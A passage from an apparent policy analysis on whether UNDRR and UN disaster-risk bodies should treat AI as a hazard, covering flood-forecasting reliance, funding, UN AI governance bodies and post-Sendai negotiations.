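The hazard list does not include AI, but UNDRR and ISC wanted to build on advances in machine learning by putting the list's profiles into a form that software can process. PreventionWeb now offers a machine-readable version, which AI systems can use.

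The useful side of AI understandably gets more attention. According to UN DESA, fewer than half of the least developed countries and only a third of small island developing states have an early warning system that covers several hazards. Better forecasts could save lives there next year. Donors who pay for them can count the villages that receive them, but no one can count the catastrophes that careful regulation of AI has prevented.

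The two subjects overlap when a disaster agency depends on AI. A forecasting model trained on 30 years of river levels may perform badly in a flood larger than any in that record. If a town relies on the model's forecast to decide against evacuating, and no longer employs its own hydrologist, people may drown as a result. UNDRR could ask governments to test such systems on extreme cases and keep a human forecaster on duty. This would address AI as a hazard without requiring a new mandate or a position on extinction.

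Other UN agencies have begun similar work. ITU's *Disaster Management* describes a group that the agency ran with the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme to set out good practice for using AI to predict, respond to and recover from natural hazards. Such practice can reduce the harm from bad models, but it still treats AI as a remedy for hazards such as floods rather than as a hazard itself.

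In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance to address the wider question of how AI might affect the world. Cass-Beggs had complained two years earlier that no UN body was clearly responsible for AI risk, which is now less true. UNDRR would have little reason to repeat the panel's work, but it could study questions that AI specialists may overlook, such as how long a hospital can run without its computers and who would bring it fuel.

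### Requests to governments and money

The fourth test is the hardest to pass because a new request or post obliges somebody to act. The available evidence suggests that the requests have changed little. According to UN DESA, the Secretary-General's 2025 report asks governments to invest in early warning and national data, and to take account of disaster risk in urban planning, infrastructure and social protection. Most of these requests would have been familiar to disaster officials in 2015. The report also acknowledges that most countries can meet only 10 to 25 per cent of their funding needs for disaster risk reduction, which leaves little room for new requests.

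The evidence on funding is thinner and comes mainly from acknowledgements, which don't give budgets. In the new edition of the hazard list, UNDRR thanks Sweden, Norway, Japan, Switzerland and Finland, its main core donors. ISC thanks an academy of sciences in Taipei for supporting the project. However, the Simon Institute had paid for the briefing note's survey and literature review, and such work can stop when an outside organisation's priorities or funds change.

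Two decisions could make the present arrangements harder to change. The first is on a global framework for disaster statistics, which the UN Statistical Commission was due to consider in 2026. UNDRR and ISC want national statistics offices to use the hazard list with that framework. Once an office has built its databases around 281 hazards, adding another means changing forms, software and training. The second decision is what will replace the Sendai Framework after 2030. IRDR expects governments to begin negotiating in 2027 and notes that any new agreement will need broad political consensus. A government that wanted UNDRR to work on AI or engineered pathogens could ask for this in the negotiations, and the agreement would set UNDRR's priorities for years.
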